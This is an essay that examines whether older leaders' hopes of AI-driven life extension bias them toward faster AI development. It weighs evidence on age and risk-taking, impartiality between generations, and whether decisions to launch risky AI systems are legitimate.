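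Willingness to take risks fell by about 0.023 standard deviations with each year of age. Over ten years, that is about half the average difference between men and women. At that rate, a 65-year-old would be roughly half a standard deviation more cautious than a 42-year-old. The decline was steady until about 65 and slower afterwards. A separate German experiment, in which people chose between lotteries for real money, found a similar pattern.

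Dohmen and colleagues also separated the effects of age from those of generation. People born in 1930 may be cautious because they lived through hard times, not because they are old. A single survey cannot be used to separate these effects, and even repeated surveys require a further assumption, because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth. The researchers assumed that attitudes varied from year to year because of the state of the economy, and used economic growth to adjust for this. They also tracked changes within the same individuals. Willingness to take risks still fell with age, though by less in the Dutch data.

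The link between age and caution about investments barely changed after adjusting for how far ahead people said they thought, so the study doesn't show that older people are cautious because they have less time to recover from losses. Dohmen and colleagues point out that the adjustment may have made little difference because most of their respondents were under 60 and had many years left. They also excluded everyone aged 80 or over, so their results don't cover people of Trump's or Ellison's age.

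A general dislike of risk would not obviously make an old person want to delay AI. If AI really were going to deliver a life-extending treatment, an 80-year-old who waited ten years for it would also be taking a risk, and a very cautious one might consider waiting the greater risk. In practice, people seldom think of ordinary ageing as a risk they are choosing to take. They may see a powerful new technology as risky and carrying on as before as safe. In that case, caution would make older people want slower AI development even though faster development would improve their own chances of survival.

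Caution about money may also be a poor guide to caution about anything else. A man who stops buying risky shares at 75 might still accept a dangerous operation. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age* describes a study of 44,076 Germans aged 18 to 85, whom researchers questioned up to nine times over ten years. Rui Mata, one of the researchers, says that changes in risk-taking may differ from one area of life to the next.

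### What polls show

Few people of any age seem to want AI sooner. If the hope of a longer life had much influence on public opinion, one would expect many older people to. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. In it, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. People of 65 and over make up slightly less than a quarter of American adults, so even if every supporter of fast development had been in that age group, they would have been little more than a fifth of it.

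In a 2025 Gallup survey that addressed the trade-off more directly, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. However, the question concerned the slowdown caused by ordinary regulation, not a ten-year halt. Age makes little difference to a person's stake in a small slowdown, so an older person who hoped to benefit from AI medicine could still have supported the rules.

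Young people are not consistently more enthusiastic about AI than old people. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in June 2025, 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and over. Yet in another Pew survey early that year, 58% of adults under 30 had tried ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those 65 and over. Both figures have probably risen since. Older people may be less worried about some effects of AI because they have seen less of it. Similarly, some older lawmakers who have never used AI know little about what it might do.

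None of these questions mentions living longer, so the answers can't show whether older people who expect life extension are keener on fast AI development than those who don't. When Pew asked Americans about life extension in 2013, 38% said they would want treatments that let them live to at least 120, while 56% said they would not. Some of those who refused may have imagined extra decades of frailty. But if many older people don't want a much longer life even when offered one, they have little reason to run risks for it. Leaders may be different, since they tend to be richer and healthier than others their age and many enjoy their work.

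### Older chief executives

Evidence from business mostly suggests that older leaders are more cautious. Serfling (2014), in *CEO age and the riskiness of corporate policies*, finds that companies with older chief executives have less volatile share prices. These executives spend less on research and development, spread their companies over more lines of business and make acquisitions that diversify them further. If this pattern held in AI, older chief executives would be less likely than younger ones to stake their companies on a huge training run.

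*How Does CEO Age Affect Firm Risk?* finds that older executives' lower spending on research is a mistake as well as a preference, because they adjust it less well than they should to their companies' opportunities. The pattern does not appear in companies with more effective corporate governance, so boards can apparently stop a chief executive's age from affecting a company's plans. That should be easier at Google DeepMind, where Hassabis answers to Alphabet, than in a company whose founder controls most of the votes.

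*Age, gender, and risk-taking* (2021), a study of senior executives at American companies in the S&P 1500, finds that executives' age and sex may affect the risk specific to their company but do not affect its systematic risk, which comes from movements in the whole market. This is unsurprising because executives have little control over the market. Catastrophic risk is different because a single company's decisions might endanger everybody.

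Companies also choose chief executives who suit them. An established manufacturer may appoint a cautious 62-year-old and a start-up a bold 35-year-old, and the two companies would then differ in risk even if neither executive changed with age. Older executives also tend to have served longer and to be closer to retirement. Research spending often takes many years to produce returns, so a successor gets the credit for what a departing executive spent. An older executive who expected AI research to save his own life would have a reason to spend more on it, but studies of ordinary research budgets cannot detect that motive.

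Soojin Yim's *The Acquisitiveness of Youth* (2013) is more informative about how executives respond to their own incentives. Chief executives usually get a large and permanent pay rise after buying another company, and a younger executive has more years in which to enjoy it. Yim found that a chief executive who was 20 years older was about 30% less likely to announce an acquisition. The difference was greatest where the executive could expect a large rise, and it did not appear in other kinds of investment. This last result does not fit easily with the lower research spending that Serfling reports, but it suggests that older executives buy fewer companies because of pay rather than because they are more cautious in general.

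Yim's study supports the idea that a private stake linked to age can affect a leader's decisions, but the stake it describes makes younger leaders hurry. A 41-year-old who builds the first superintelligence could enjoy the money, fame and influence for decades, while an 82-year-old would have much less time to do so. For leaders who don't expect AI to cure ageing, these rewards become a weaker reason to hurry as they get older. This might help explain why relatively young executives have built AI so fast despite having little to gain from it medically.

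In *That Could Have Been Me* (2020), Guoli Chen, Craig Crossland and Sterling Huang studied the fear of death more directly, by looking at companies where a board member had died. They reasoned that the death would remind the chief executive of their own mortality. Those companies afterwards scored higher on measures of social responsibility than comparable companies where no director had died. Thinking about death seems to have made the executives want to help others or leave something worthwhile behind.

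That result does not fit well with the idea that an older leader who fears death will risk everyone's lives. However, the executives in the study could do nothing to avoid dying, whereas a leader who believed that AI might cure ageing would think he had a chance of doing so. Wanting to leave something worthwhile behind can also make a leader hurry, as it may for Son.

### Older and younger mayors

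Towns provide better comparisons than companies because a close election is almost like choosing a leader at random. A town where a younger candidate narrowly beat an older one is probably much like a town where the older candidate narrowly won. Alberto Alesina, Traviss Cassidy and Ugo Troiano compared Italian towns this way in *Old and Young Politicians*. Younger mayors increased spending before elections and obtained more money from higher levels of government. The economists attribute this to younger politicians having longer careers ahead of them and so caring more about winning.

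In this case the younger leaders put short-term gain first, as in Yim's study of acquisitions. Studies of mayors suggest the opposite. Charles McClean found that younger mayors in Japan spent more on child welfare, and Ricardo Dahis and colleagues found that young mayors in Brazil reduced deforestation. Both results fit the idea that younger politicians give more weight to a future that they or people like them will live to see. An older politician who discounts the state of the rainforest in 2070 might also discount a catastrophe that would deprive young people of fifty years of life.

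These findings are compatible if each group of mayors was responding to the incentives that came with its age. Mayors have more reason to care about the next election if they have a long career ahead, and about the distant future if they expect to live to see it. But mayors who spend more on children may do so because they have young children themselves or sympathise with other parents, not because they are thinking about the distant future.

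Mayors are also in a very different position from the heads of government who might slow AI by years. Many of the "older" candidates in such studies are in their fifties or sixties, and none of them had to weigh their own survival against a danger to everyone else. An older mayor who cared too little about forests would neglect a problem, whereas the hypothesis about AI is that an older leader would push for a risky project because he hopes to benefit from it.

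### Telling age from generation and seniority

Someone who is 80 in 2026 was nearly 50 before most people had heard of the internet. If people that age are wary of AI, the reason may be their generation more than their age. Today's 42-year-olds will presumably still be comfortable with computers at 80. Wariness that comes from unfamiliarity would then fade over the coming decades, but an 80-year-old's annual risk of death would still be high unless medicine had improved a great deal. Personal stakes that come from age could therefore influence future leaders more, even if they have little influence on present ones.

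Seniority is just as hard to separate from age. Older legislators often have safer seats and more powerful posts, which give them more freedom to act on their motives. Older founders may hold more shares. Comparing close elections between older and younger candidates makes the towns comparable but doesn't remove other differences between the candidates. The older one may also have more experience, different allies and less interest in higher office.

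Only a few of the studies deal with these problems well. Dohmen and colleagues followed the same people as they aged, and McGuirk and colleagues followed the same legislators as their sons grew too old for the draft. When a son passed the age limit, his father's personal stake changed within a day, while the father's generation and seniority stayed the same. Leaders themselves age too gradually for a comparison like that.

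The average opinion of older leaders cannot show whether a personal stake biases them. Suppose that the hope of living longer makes 80-year-old legislators 10 percentage points more likely to oppose a pause, while caution and unfamiliarity make them 20 points less likely. They would look more careful than their younger colleagues even though the stake was biasing them. Conversely, if older leaders all wanted speed, the reason might be rivalry with China.

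A better test would look for patterns that only an age-driven stake would produce. Older people who expect AI to cure ageing should favour speed more than people of the same age who don't. Among people in their twenties, the same belief should, if anything, encourage patience. Older believers should also object much less to a six-week pause than to a ten-year halt, whereas someone who dislikes regulation in general might object to both.

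Researchers could test this hypothesis cheaply on ordinary people. They could tell a randomly chosen half of a large sample that some experts expect AI to make rejuvenation possible, then ask everyone how long a pause they would support. If the information made older people less willing to wait but did not change younger people's answers, that would be the first direct evidence for the hypothesis. There are too few leaders for such an experiment, and they would be unlikely to answer frankly.

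For an individual leader, the nearest equivalent to the son's birthday is a serious diagnosis, which sharply raises their chance of dying soon without changing their generation or position. If a leader who supported a long pause turned against it after learning they had five years to live, that would suggest personal stakes had influenced them, though illness can change a person in many other ways. Amodei's cancer is a poor test because doctors caught it early, and it may have done little to reduce his life expectancy.

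## Whether an impartial decision would favour the old, the young or neither

If researchers showed that some older leaders oppose a pause because they hope AI will lengthen their lives, those leaders would be biased but might still be right. About 600 million people would die of ordinary causes during a ten-year pause, and a president who rejected it purely to save himself might also save many of them. A leader with no personal stake could still underestimate the danger and cause everyone's death.

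### A selfish motive and a sound argument

The case for speed rests on death rates, estimates of catastrophe risk with and without a delay, and arithmetic to compare them. Anyone can check the death rates and the arithmetic, so it does not matter who presents them. But the risk estimates are personal judgements, often made by people who have seen systems that outsiders have not, so a selfish motive is a good reason to trust the speaker less.

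How much less depends on how the motive affects what they report. Suppose a new system is as likely to be safe as dangerous. An unbiased adviser would call a safe system safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 20% of the time. If she calls the new system safe, the chance that it is safe rises from 50% to 82%. An adviser who badly wants to launch would call a safe system safe 98% of the time and a dangerous one safe 60% of the time, so his word raises the chance only to 62%. But a warning from him raises the chance that the system is dangerous to 95%, compared with 89% for a warning from her. A warning from an 80-year-old who longs for a cure for ageing therefore deserves more weight than the same warning from someone of 30.

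A moral argument is no stronger or weaker because of who makes it. In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), the health economist Alan Williams explored the idea that people who have already had a long life have a weaker claim to medical care. He included himself, calling for "self-restraint by us elderly" in a passage quoted in *One and done?*. His willingness to argue against his own interest is good evidence that he was sincere, but his argument would be no worse if a 25-year-old had made it.

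Age alone is also a poor guide to whether someone favours faster AI development. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Olle Häggström says he is 58, an age at which a self-interested person might mildly favour speed, yet he finds the case for it abhorrent. He also worried that ambition and a desire for glory would lead Amodei to race ahead, since intelligence does not reliably protect people from motivated reasoning. But later that year Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

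### Counting everyone alive equally

Impartiality means giving equal interests equal weight, including the decision-maker's own. The philosopher John Rawls pictured this as people choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, applies the idea to a single ventilator that could save either a 20-year-old or a 60-year-old. The younger patient would live roughly another 60 years and the older one roughly 20, so someone who didn't know which patient they would be should want the doctors to save the younger.

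With full rejuvenation, the young could no longer be favoured for having more years left, because an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old would both have about 1,400 years ahead of them. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know their own age, would mainly want the AI launch date that gave a randomly chosen person the best chance of living to receive the treatment.

That date can be roughly estimated from Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8% of everyone alive. Under the timing rule, an extra year of safety work is worthwhile if it lowers a 10% catastrophe risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. If the treatment is ten years away, a self-interested 25-year-old American would accept the extra year for a reduction of about 0.2 points, but an 80-year-old would not accept it for any reduction.

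The impartial answer is much closer to what the young want, because most people are fairly young (the median age worldwide is a little over 30). A selfish 25-year-old would choose wrongly only if the year's work were worth between 0.2 and 0.7 points, while a selfish 80-year-old would choose wrongly whenever it was worth more than 0.7. These figures assume that the treatment reaches everyone at once, in rich and poor countries alike, and that death rates stay as they are until then.

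### Who is worse off

Some philosophers, called prioritarians, think an impartial decision should give extra weight to people who are badly off. To them, a year of life matters more if it goes to someone who has had little than to someone who has had plenty. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should want an earlier launch than people who add up everyone's gains equally, because the poor and the sick would gain most from it. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

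Whether old people count as badly off because of their age depends on how one measures disadvantage. Bostrom considers four measures and tests one of them with a medical case. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30. Only one dose of a therapy exists, and whoever receives it will live to 50. The table shows what each measure implies for allocating the dose and for launching advanced AI.

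| What makes a person worse off | Who that tends to be | Effect on the best launch date | Who has the stronger claim to the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few years remaining | The old | Earlier | The 20-year-old |
| Few years lived so far | The young | Later | The 10-year-old |
| A short total lifespan | Older people in rich countries, according to Bostrom | Earlier, according to Bostrom | Neither |
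| Dying before about 70 | The young | Much later | Neither |

Bostrom uses the case to reject counting the years a person has already lived. Both patients will live to 30 without treatment and to 50 with it, so it seems odd to prefer the 10-year-old just because more of his 30 years are still to come. Bostrom thinks their claims are equal or, if not, that the 20-year-old's is stronger because he will die sooner.

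Giving priority to people with fewer years left supports old people's wish for speed more than other views do, but the support is limited. People aged 65 and over make up about a tenth of the world's population and roughly three-fifths of its deaths. If each of them counted three times as much as a younger person, an extra year of delay would have to reduce the risk by about 1.3 percentage points to be justified, up from 0.7. Someone who held this view would launch sooner than someone who counted everyone equally, but would still be far more willing to wait than a selfish 80-year-old.

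Total lifespan is harder to apply. At the American death rates of 2024, an 80-year-old can expect to die at about 89, a 65-year-old at 85 and a 42-year-old at 81, since the older ones have already survived the dangers of earlier life. On those figures, the young will have the shorter lives. Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion for rich countries by assuming that medicine will keep improving, which would help the young most. Medicine would have to add about eight years to the 42-year-old's life to match the 80-year-old's. That is possible over four decades, but American life expectancy rose by only a few months between 2010 and 2024. Bostrom isn't sure who is worse off in poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

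His conclusion is much better supported if radical life extension is coming even without advanced AI. Suppose it would arrive in 30 years. Most people now under 40 would live to receive it and might reach 200, while almost all of today's 80-year-olds would die before 100. The old would be far worse off over their whole lives than the young, so a prioritarian would have a strong reason to speed up AI development for their sake.

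*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) uses prioritarian reasoning to favour the young. It discusses a case where one drug could give ten more years of healthy life to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. A prioritarian converts each person's lifetime well-being into a score that rises more slowly as well-being increases, then adds up the scores. If the score is the square root of years lived, going from 20 to 30 adds about 1.0 and going from 70 to 80 adds about 0.6, so the younger patient should get the drug. The same calculation gives a tie in Bostrom's case, because both of his patients would go from 30 years to 50.

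Launching AI early risks killing a 25-year-old, and launching it late may leave an 80-year-old to die at 89 without the treatment. Dying at 25 is ordinarily far worse than dying at 89, but if both people could otherwise have lived about 1,400 years longer, both lose almost all of the life they could have had. With the square-root score, the younger person's loss counts only about an eighth more than the older one's. Giving more priority to the badly off would widen the gap, but a person's present age matters less as the possible gain in lifespan grows.

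### A fair innings and a full cup

In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris gave the best-known argument for treating old age as a limit. He argued that everyone should have an equal chance of a "fair innings", which he put at about 70 years of life. In a passage that Adler and colleagues quote, he calls any years beyond that a "sort of bonus", which society may withdraw if other people need help to reach that age. In his view, people below it have equal claims, whether they are 20 or 60.

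Williams says this view reflects a feeling that people who die early have been cheated, while those who live past the normal span are "living on borrowed time". He wanted to count the quality of a life as well as its length, so someone who had been ill for decades might not have had a fair innings at 75. He also concluded that fairness between generations would require favouring the young more than efficiency alone does.

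Harris's view would count heavily against haste, since a premature launch could prevent billions of people from reaching 70 in order to give others bonus years. It is less clear which leaders have already had a fair innings. Savulescu suggests that this might now mean living to 80 or 85, in which case Xi, at 73, has not yet had one.

Bostrom's related but different "full cup" idea is that a person gains little from living much beyond 70 because their life is already full. This would favour delay because a successful launch would be worth less if most of the extra centuries added little. The young would also have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe, while the old would have very little. The young would also count as worse off, because they cannot be sure of reaching 70.

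Bostrom rejects the full cup because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and bleak prospects. Rejuvenation would restore people's health, and their friends and family could expect to live on too, so he sees no reason why life should stop being worth having at 70. Even without rejuvenation, the hospital patients over 80 who would give up so little time for better health valued their lives more than the people deciding for them thought they did.

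This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a healthy 90-year-old has nothing to live for, but not to Harris, who can agree that the extra years would be wonderful and still think that people who have had 80 years should wait behind people who have had 25. Bostrom notes a separate problem, that the fair innings threshold depends on how long people normally live. If people commonly lived to 500, someone who died at 89 would not have had a fair innings.

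According to *Systemising triage*, only a few of the guidelines for rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic adopted the fair innings view, and Spain's health ministry rejected it as a violation of equal human dignity. Its defenders reply that age is unlike race or sex, because everyone who is old was once young and had priority then. That reply works for ventilators but not for a cure for ageing. Nobody who is 80 today had any chance of a cure at 20, so nothing in their earlier lives makes up for having to wait for one now.

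Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, objects that age is a poor measure of how much good a person has had from life. At 34, when he wrote the article, he thought that if he died that day he would still have had a better life than some people of 70 or more. He draws on the philosopher Christine Overall, who defended radical life extension against the charge that it unfairly favours the old. She pointed out that racism, sexism and other injustices have kept many old people from enjoying much of what life offers. Davies is more sympathetic to giving priority to children, since those who die in childhood are always among the worst off. An AI catastrophe would kill about two billion children.

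Old people's wish for speed can therefore be a serious moral claim, and a leader who acts on it is not necessarily being partial. A 40-year-old president might hurry AI for the sake of poor and sick people in their seventies who will otherwise die without having had much of a life. An 80-year-old president could act for the same reason, provided he would choose the same pace if he were 40. But the claim is strongest for people who have had the least, and Ellison and Trump are not among them.

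### Dying in the same catastrophe

Older leaders accused of not caring about safety can fairly reply that a catastrophe would kill them too. They cannot benefit from the treatment unless the launch succeeds, so on any given launch date an 80-year-old and a 25-year-old should want the system to be equally safe, but their interests diverge over how long to wait.

Their losses from a catastrophe now would also be very unequal. At American life expectancies, a 10% risk of immediate death reduces life expectancy by about 0.9 years for an 80-year-old and 5.5 years for a 25-year-old. The young would lose a much better chance of rejuvenation too, and of the very long life it would bring. If developers waited 20 years and then launched safely, about 97% of today's 25-year-olds would live to benefit, compared with fewer than 4% of today's 80-year-olds.

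*Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* describes "proportional shortfall", which ranks patients by the share of their remaining healthy life that an illness would take. A catastrophe would take all of it from everybody, so by this measure the old and the young would lose equally. However, a man killed an hour before his natural death would also lose as much as a newborn baby who was killed, which few people would accept. In studies based on hypothetical cases, people's preferences fitted the fair innings view better than proportional shortfall.

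### No neutral age

Older leaders might argue that the young are not impartial either. People in their twenties have time to wait, so they lose little by being cautious and can easily describe their caution as prudence.

There is some evidence that the old and the young each lean towards rules that suit them, though self-interest doesn't seem to determine their views. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025) had about 2,000 members of the public and 1,250 clinicians rate rules for rationing treatment. The older the respondents were, the less they approved of rules that favour the young. But in another survey, *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, respondents in every age group gave more ventilators on average to younger patients than to older ones.

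In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived first. Older participants tended to object, but they favoured the younger patient when first asked to imagine having an even chance of being either one. The result held in a second study of 1,276 people. It may not extend to a president whose own survival is at stake.

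If no age is neutral, putting younger people in charge would not make the decision impartial. Bostrom describes one way this could go wrong, in which the people who control the launch are always healthy and middle-aged, and so prefer to wait. By the time their chosen date arrives, a new group of the same age may have replaced them, with its own reasons for delay.

In the earlier example, where a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, a rough calculation suggests that a 42-year-old American does best to wait 18 or 19 years. But if a new 42-year-old took over the decision every year, none of them would want to launch for about 29 years. The first would be 71 by then and would have wanted the launch a decade earlier. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

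The lack of a neutral age is an equally bad argument for leaving the choice to the old. When both sides have an interest, that is a reason to hear both, and one side's bias does not entitle the other to decide alone. The biases also differ in size. On the earlier figures, the 25-year-old's preferred threshold is half a percentage point from the impartial one, while the 80-year-old's is more than nine points away.

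### People not yet born

All these comparisons leave out future generations, who cannot gain from extending the lives of people alive today and would never exist if humanity died out. One forum post describes a choice between launching AI now with a 50% risk of extinction and launching it in 70 years with a 1% risk. A selfish 55-year-old might choose to launch now, giving up perhaps 15 to 50 more years of life for an even chance of living for millennia. Someone who cared equally about everyone who might ever live would find that choice abhorrent.

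Young people would also be tempted to launch now. A 25-year-old has only about a one in ten chance of living another 70 years, so an immediate launch would make them far more likely to live to receive the treatment. In this example, selfish people of every age would favour launching now, and later generations would disagree with them.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom put the interests of future people first. He calculated that each year of delay in developing very advanced technology prevents an enormous number of possible happy lives. Yet he concluded that utilitarians should try to make progress as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible, because extinction would prevent incomparably more. Future people would still want advanced AI eventually, especially if it protected them from other dangers. He left a similar analysis out of his 2026 paper, and writes that it "might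 never get done". Häggström thinks the omission was a serious mistake in a paper that policymakers might read.

On a person-affecting view, the omission is harmless, because people who never exist lose nothing. The usual objection is the non-identity problem. If nobody is worse off for never having existed, it seems permissible for parents to have a child whose life is barely worth living instead of a different child whose life would be wonderful. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* reports that more and more philosophers now accept this conclusion, while others have devised versions of the view that avoid it. The dispute is far from settled, and a leader who ignores future people is taking a side in it.

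Most living people seem to care about the future of humanity. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that roughly two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. A duty to protect future generations was among the main reasons. But the Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight priorities for society, below reducing homelessness and improving law and order. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that people did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left a few survivors to rebuild. People who care most about future generations consider extinction far worse than such a disaster, because it leaves no one to rebuild.

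If humanity could otherwise last another million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, a one-year delay would deprive future people of a millionth of that time. The delay would still benefit them overall if it lowered the risk of extinction by just 0.0001 percentage points. A self-interested 42-year-old would want a reduction about 4,000 times as large before agreeing to wait.

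## Whether such decisions are legitimate

A leader who weighs the interests of old and young fairly, and picks the right launch date, might still have no right to make that decision. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the family he is carrying whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. They refuse, but the driver did ask for their consent. Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whom OpenAI's models might endanger.

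Legitimacy, in the moral sense, is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes this sense from a descriptive one, associated with the sociologist Max Weber, in which a government is legitimate if the people under it believe it is. A government can be legitimate in one sense but not the other.

### What could give someone the right

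According to *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024), many philosophers think people have a right not to be put at risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. Taken strictly, such a right would forbid almost everything, since even a careful driver might hit someone. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid this problem. The first sets a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, and the second lets other considerations outweigh the right. If the risk of catastrophe from AI is anywhere near 10%, no plausible threshold would permit it. Someone who says the benefits outweigh the right must still explain why the decision is theirs to make.

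Decision-makers might defend the legitimacy of their decisions by appealing to the consent of the people at risk, to having won an election, to a fair procedure open to everyone affected, or to good results.

An elected legislature has the strongest claim to make such decisions legitimately. Legislators impose risks on citizens whenever they set a speed limit or permit a nuclear power station, and voters can remove them. A legislator's age weakens their mandate only if it leads them to neglect some of the people they represent. But the mandate comes from one country. The roughly 155 million Americans who voted in 2024 were less than 2% of the world's people, and an AI catastrophe would also kill the rest.

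A company's chief executive has no mandate from the public, whatever their age. People who never chose to use the company's product bear the same risk as its customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies "significant legitimacy problems" when a private company makes decisions that could affect all of humanity. Transparency does not solve these problems. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that sets out how its Claude models should behave, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that such transparency is different from democratic authorisation, however seriously the company takes the task. The public could not vote out an 80-year-old chief executive, who would have no less authority than Altman has at 41 but might have a stronger personal reason to hurry.

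A company could launch a system with a legislature's authority if the legislature had examined the planned launch and approved it. Neither California nor the European Union approves launches this way under its present laws.

Investors are less directly involved in the danger because they pay for AI but do not launch it. People may normally spend their own money without asking anyone. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) discusses a limit to this freedom, using Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from a giant gun in Texas. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, and one of them sends soldiers to stop him. Owning the gun does not entitle him to change other people's climate. An 82-year-old who paid for superintelligence in the hope of a cure would be in a similar position,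 except that he would need a company to launch it.

People who lack the authority to take a risk cannot get it from good results that have not happened yet. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite. Physicists now know that it could not have, but as Häggström says, the people in charge did not know that. They could appeal only to the results they expected, and an AI company is in the same position. Expected results depend on estimates of risk, and the people who make those estimates may be the ones who want to launch.

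The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether a fair procedure is enough to make a democratic decision legitimate or whether the decision must also be good. If it must, even a worldwide vote might not authorise a reckless launch.

### Asking the world

*Risk Ethics* explains that a natural way to apply a social contract to risk is to require the consent of everyone involved. Häggström considers informed consent, the version doctors use, and decides that it does not suit large engineering projects. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any project that affected millions of people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that consent without a veto would no longer be informed consent, because individuals could not opt out.

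In his 2025 paper, Häggström therefore asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he goes further and asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". He again rejects requiring unanimity, which would amount to a ban, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

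An American election could meet the first standard and still leave out about 96% of the world's people. No existing institution could hold the vote the second requires. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies mathematically how to derive a society's consent from that of its members, and one of its principles is that no option should pass if only a few people consent to it. But rules for counting votes do not determine who should be allowed to vote.

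People would also need to know what they were agreeing to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35.

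A self-interested person's Faust parameter also depends on age, since people with few years left have less to lose. A leader who used his own parameter to decide for everyone would impose his age group's preferences, even if he didn't intend to favour that group.

In an online discussion of his 2026 paper, Bostrom observed that societies normally decide on a much narrower basis than his analysis, which counts everyone alive. Voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now and care relatively little about foreigners. He is right about how governments behave. Nobody consulted the world's population before the atomic test, for example. But he was answering critics who wanted him to count future generations. Most decisions that neglect foreigners do not kill them, whereas decisions about AI could, and his point does not show that governments are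 entitled to ignore the people they endanger.

A more serious objection to Häggström is that a majority can also block a treatment that the dying need. The people who will die of ordinary causes in any given year make up less than 1% of the world's population, so the rest could always outvote them. If the launch would have gone well, a vote to delay it would deprive them of centuries of life, and they would not have consented to the delay either.

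Doctors can sometimes let a dying patient try an experimental drug, because the danger falls mainly on the patient. Superintelligence is different, because an 80-year-old who accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe for himself also imposes it on his granddaughter. He is more like a dying passenger in Häggström's taxi who wants it to jump the bridge to reach a hospital. He is not entitled to decide for the other passengers, though they should take his need seriously and might be right to agree.

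Requiring a "solid" majority to launch favors delay. If the bar were 60% and 55% of the world wanted to launch, the other 45% would get their way. One defense is that the world can reverse a mistaken delay but not a failed launch. But the reversal would come too late for everyone who died during the delay, most of whom would be old.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building such systems. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could go ahead safely and under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

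More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the Statement by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, was 77. A self-interested man of that age would support a ban with no end date only if he thought the danger was very great.

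The Statement is stricter than Häggström in one respect, because a hopeful majority could not authorise a launch that scientists thought unsafe. It is vaguer about public agreement, since it does not specify which country's public must agree, how large the majority must be, or who would measure it. Public buy-in was plainly missing in at least the United States, where only 5% supported fast, unregulated development in the institute's own poll that month.

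### Everyone affected

If a decision could kill people in every country, it is hard to see why approval by one country's public should be enough. Fung and Gray trace this thought to the Code of Justinian's rule that what touches all must be approved by all. The modern version, the all-affected principle, is that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision was probably the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he saw that it could have strange consequences. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Another theorist, Robert Goodin, accepts that kind of conclusion and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on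 every decision that might affect them.

A rival principle gives a say only to people subject to an authority's rule. *Who Should Decide?* notes that both principles imply that democracy should become global to some degree. A launch that might kill everyone affects everyone, though it is often hard to work out whom other decisions affect.

How much say each person should have is harder to settle. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people have a right to take part because their interests are at stake, it is not obvious that their rights should be equal. Fung and Gray think it more natural to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, though this would be harder to carry out.

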